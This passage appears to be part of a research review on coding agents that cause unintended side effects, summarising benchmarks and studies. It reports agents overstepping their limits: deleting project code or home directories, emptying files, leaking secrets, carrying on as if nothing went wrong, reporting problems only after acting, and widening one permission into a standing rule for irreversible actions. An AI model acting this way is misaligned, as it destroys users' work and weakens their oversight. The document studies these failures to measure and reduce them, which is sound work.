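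Overwriting and similar changes to files made up 44% of these cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. A rule that looks for deletion can miss overwriting. An agent that replaces a program with a placeholder has destroyed the program, but the file is still there, like the hard drive in Turner's magnet example.

In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets, which version control usually doesn't cover. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to fix and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup. The other 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%.

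Many of the causes were mundane. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 28 reports, the software had dropped a relevant instruction from the user when shortening a long conversation. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

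These shares don't measure how often agents damage files. People are more likely to post about a lost home directory than about a file they restored in a minute, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports are drawn from. The 40% is probably too high for file damage in general, but real users do suffer permanent losses.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the change looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. Deletions can be undone until the user accepts them, but a password leak can't, so the system asks the user before the agent reads protected files.

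### Deciding that an effect was unintended

To measure side effects directly, a benchmark needs a rule for which effects the user didn't want. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses narrow instructions, so almost anything extra counts as unwanted. Its roughly 7,400 tasks come from 115 real software projects and include completing a function, deleting a named file and moving a function to another file. A program compares the project before and after each run and flags any file that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. A language model reads the logs for other changes, such as installing software, and its labels for these changes agreed with human labels in 92.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

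They tested ten combinations of model and framework on 1,000 tasks each. The rate of unrequested deletion depended heavily on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Runs with an unrequested deletion | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0–0.5% | 0% |
| Managing files | 3.5–24% | 12% |
| Running or testing code | 0–3.5% | 0% |

Some of the deletions in the middle row were mistakes about what to delete. In one task, agents had to find and remove a file that didn't belong in a folder, and those that didn't check how the files were connected removed the wrong one. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

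Such a strict comparison also counts trivial changes that a user might not notice. In the coding tasks, the highest rate of unwanted edits, 59%, was for changes to the written description of the function the agent had to complete.

Do and colleagues tried to reduce all these problems with written rules, such as telling the agent to inspect relevant files first. The average rate of misbehaviour barely changed, going from 12.8% to 13.0% in one framework and from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. Combining rules with narrower tools selected for each task, such as one that can edit only a single function, lowered the rate to 6.1% and 12.3% respectively. Agents in the second framework could still bypass the narrow tools by using the framework's general ones.

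*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies vaguer requests, where it is less obvious what the user would mind. A language model takes an ordinary task that already has a test for success, slightly rewrites the request to make it less specific or give the agent more discretion, and writes a second test that detects one particular harm. Another agent then attempts the task. If it succeeds and also causes the harm, the task becomes a candidate. Otherwise, the model revises the task, up to four times.

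In one example, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent's script meets the request by emptying the source file after copying it, but the user never said that the script could erase its contents.

An effect counts as unintended here if it falls outside a reasonable reading of the request and a careful agent could have avoided it. Two language models scored the 1,046 candidates partly on this definition, and the researchers kept the best 150. Three people then checked 25 of those and accepted 84% as valid by majority vote. They agreed with one another only moderately, as one might expect when people have to judge what an imaginary user would have wanted.

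The researchers then tested four stronger models that had played no part in building the benchmark.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |

On average, agents completed the task and caused the harm in 58.2% of runs. About half of the tasks involve deleting, wiping or truncating something. If 16% of the tasks are invalid and every run on them was counted as harmful, the rate on the valid tasks would still be about 50%.

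The result shows that newer models also cause harm on many of the tasks that weaker models were used to find. It doesn't estimate how often coding agents cause harm, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which an agent had already done so. In the example with the emptied file, the agent found a destructive step that helped with the task and treated its usefulness as permission, which is close to the problem of an agent that has to break eggs beside a vase.

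### Whether asking first helps

In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the simulated user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Overstepping was less common in runs with consultation for every model and framework, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and the kind of work.

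The timing of agents' questions makes it doubtful that asking prevents oversteps. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked anything, the first question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Counting only runs in which a question came before any overstep would give an overstep rate of about 5%, but that comparison is biased in favor of asking, since an agent that oversteps immediately has no chance to ask first.

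Some tasks may make the limits easier to see, which could lead an agent both to ask questions and to stay within the limits. The count includes questions about anything, so an agent that asks about a date and then deletes a file without checking first still counts as having asked. The simulated user always knows what is forbidden and never gets tired, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved most of the actions outside their task.

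*OverAct* (2026) compared several additions to an agent's prompt. Among those that didn't require knowing the right tools in advance, telling the agent to ask for clarification reduced unnecessary tool use the most. Part of this reduction is built into the scoring, because an agent that asked a question got no answer and so used no tools. Exact lists of permitted tools worked well without lowering task completion, but when a list included extra tools, agents used them roughly in proportion to their number. A whitelist that includes a few unneeded tools therefore gives limited protection.

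*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a check on irreversible actions. When users wrongly accused agents of mistakes, the agents often damaged correct work while trying to fix it. The check blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which cut over-correction by about 72%. Because either condition could release the command, the result doesn't isolate the effect of asking the user, but it is decent evidence for stopping an agent before it runs a destructive command.

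### When agents ask

By default, agents don't reliably ask before taking actions where a mistake would spread and be irreversible. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software-maintenance instructions. The versions varied in how clear the goal was, how precisely the request named its target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would spread and be irreversible. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would not. They overstepped in 56–68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the configuration.

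How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered far more. When the instruction named it exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were both correct and within scope. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%, although agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, while a dangerous action with a clear target doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' robot doesn't have this problem, because it starts with a list of features it may not change without asking.

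The framework also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its developer's framework and in 10.5% of runs in another, where it more often stopped without acting or asking.

Models seem more careful when they judge an action than when they carry it out. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models proposed actions and asked whether to proceed. In one pair of scenarios, a user asks for a tidy downloads folder, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other. Across such pairs, models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Some pairs also differed in other ways, so the size of the effect of irreversibility is uncertain.

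Pochampally then gave the models some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, and every model asked less often. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, although a way to ask was always available. The second test didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and either change could explain the drop. When the agents asked a simple permission question and got a yes, they went ahead 97.5% of the time.

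In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), several other agents were much more willing to proceed when the action could be undone. But agents can notice a problem and report it only after acting. In one setting where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned in 63% of runs that another item had also matched the request.

Agents stay within a task's limits much more often when they are told clearly what those limits are. Three models that Pochampally tested with written rules about when to act and when to ask made the right choice at least 97% of the time. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped in a set of tasks whose prompts stated what it was allowed to do. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same tasks.

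An agent can also extend a permission beyond the task it was meant for. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file the user added that morning. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note for future sessions that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions".
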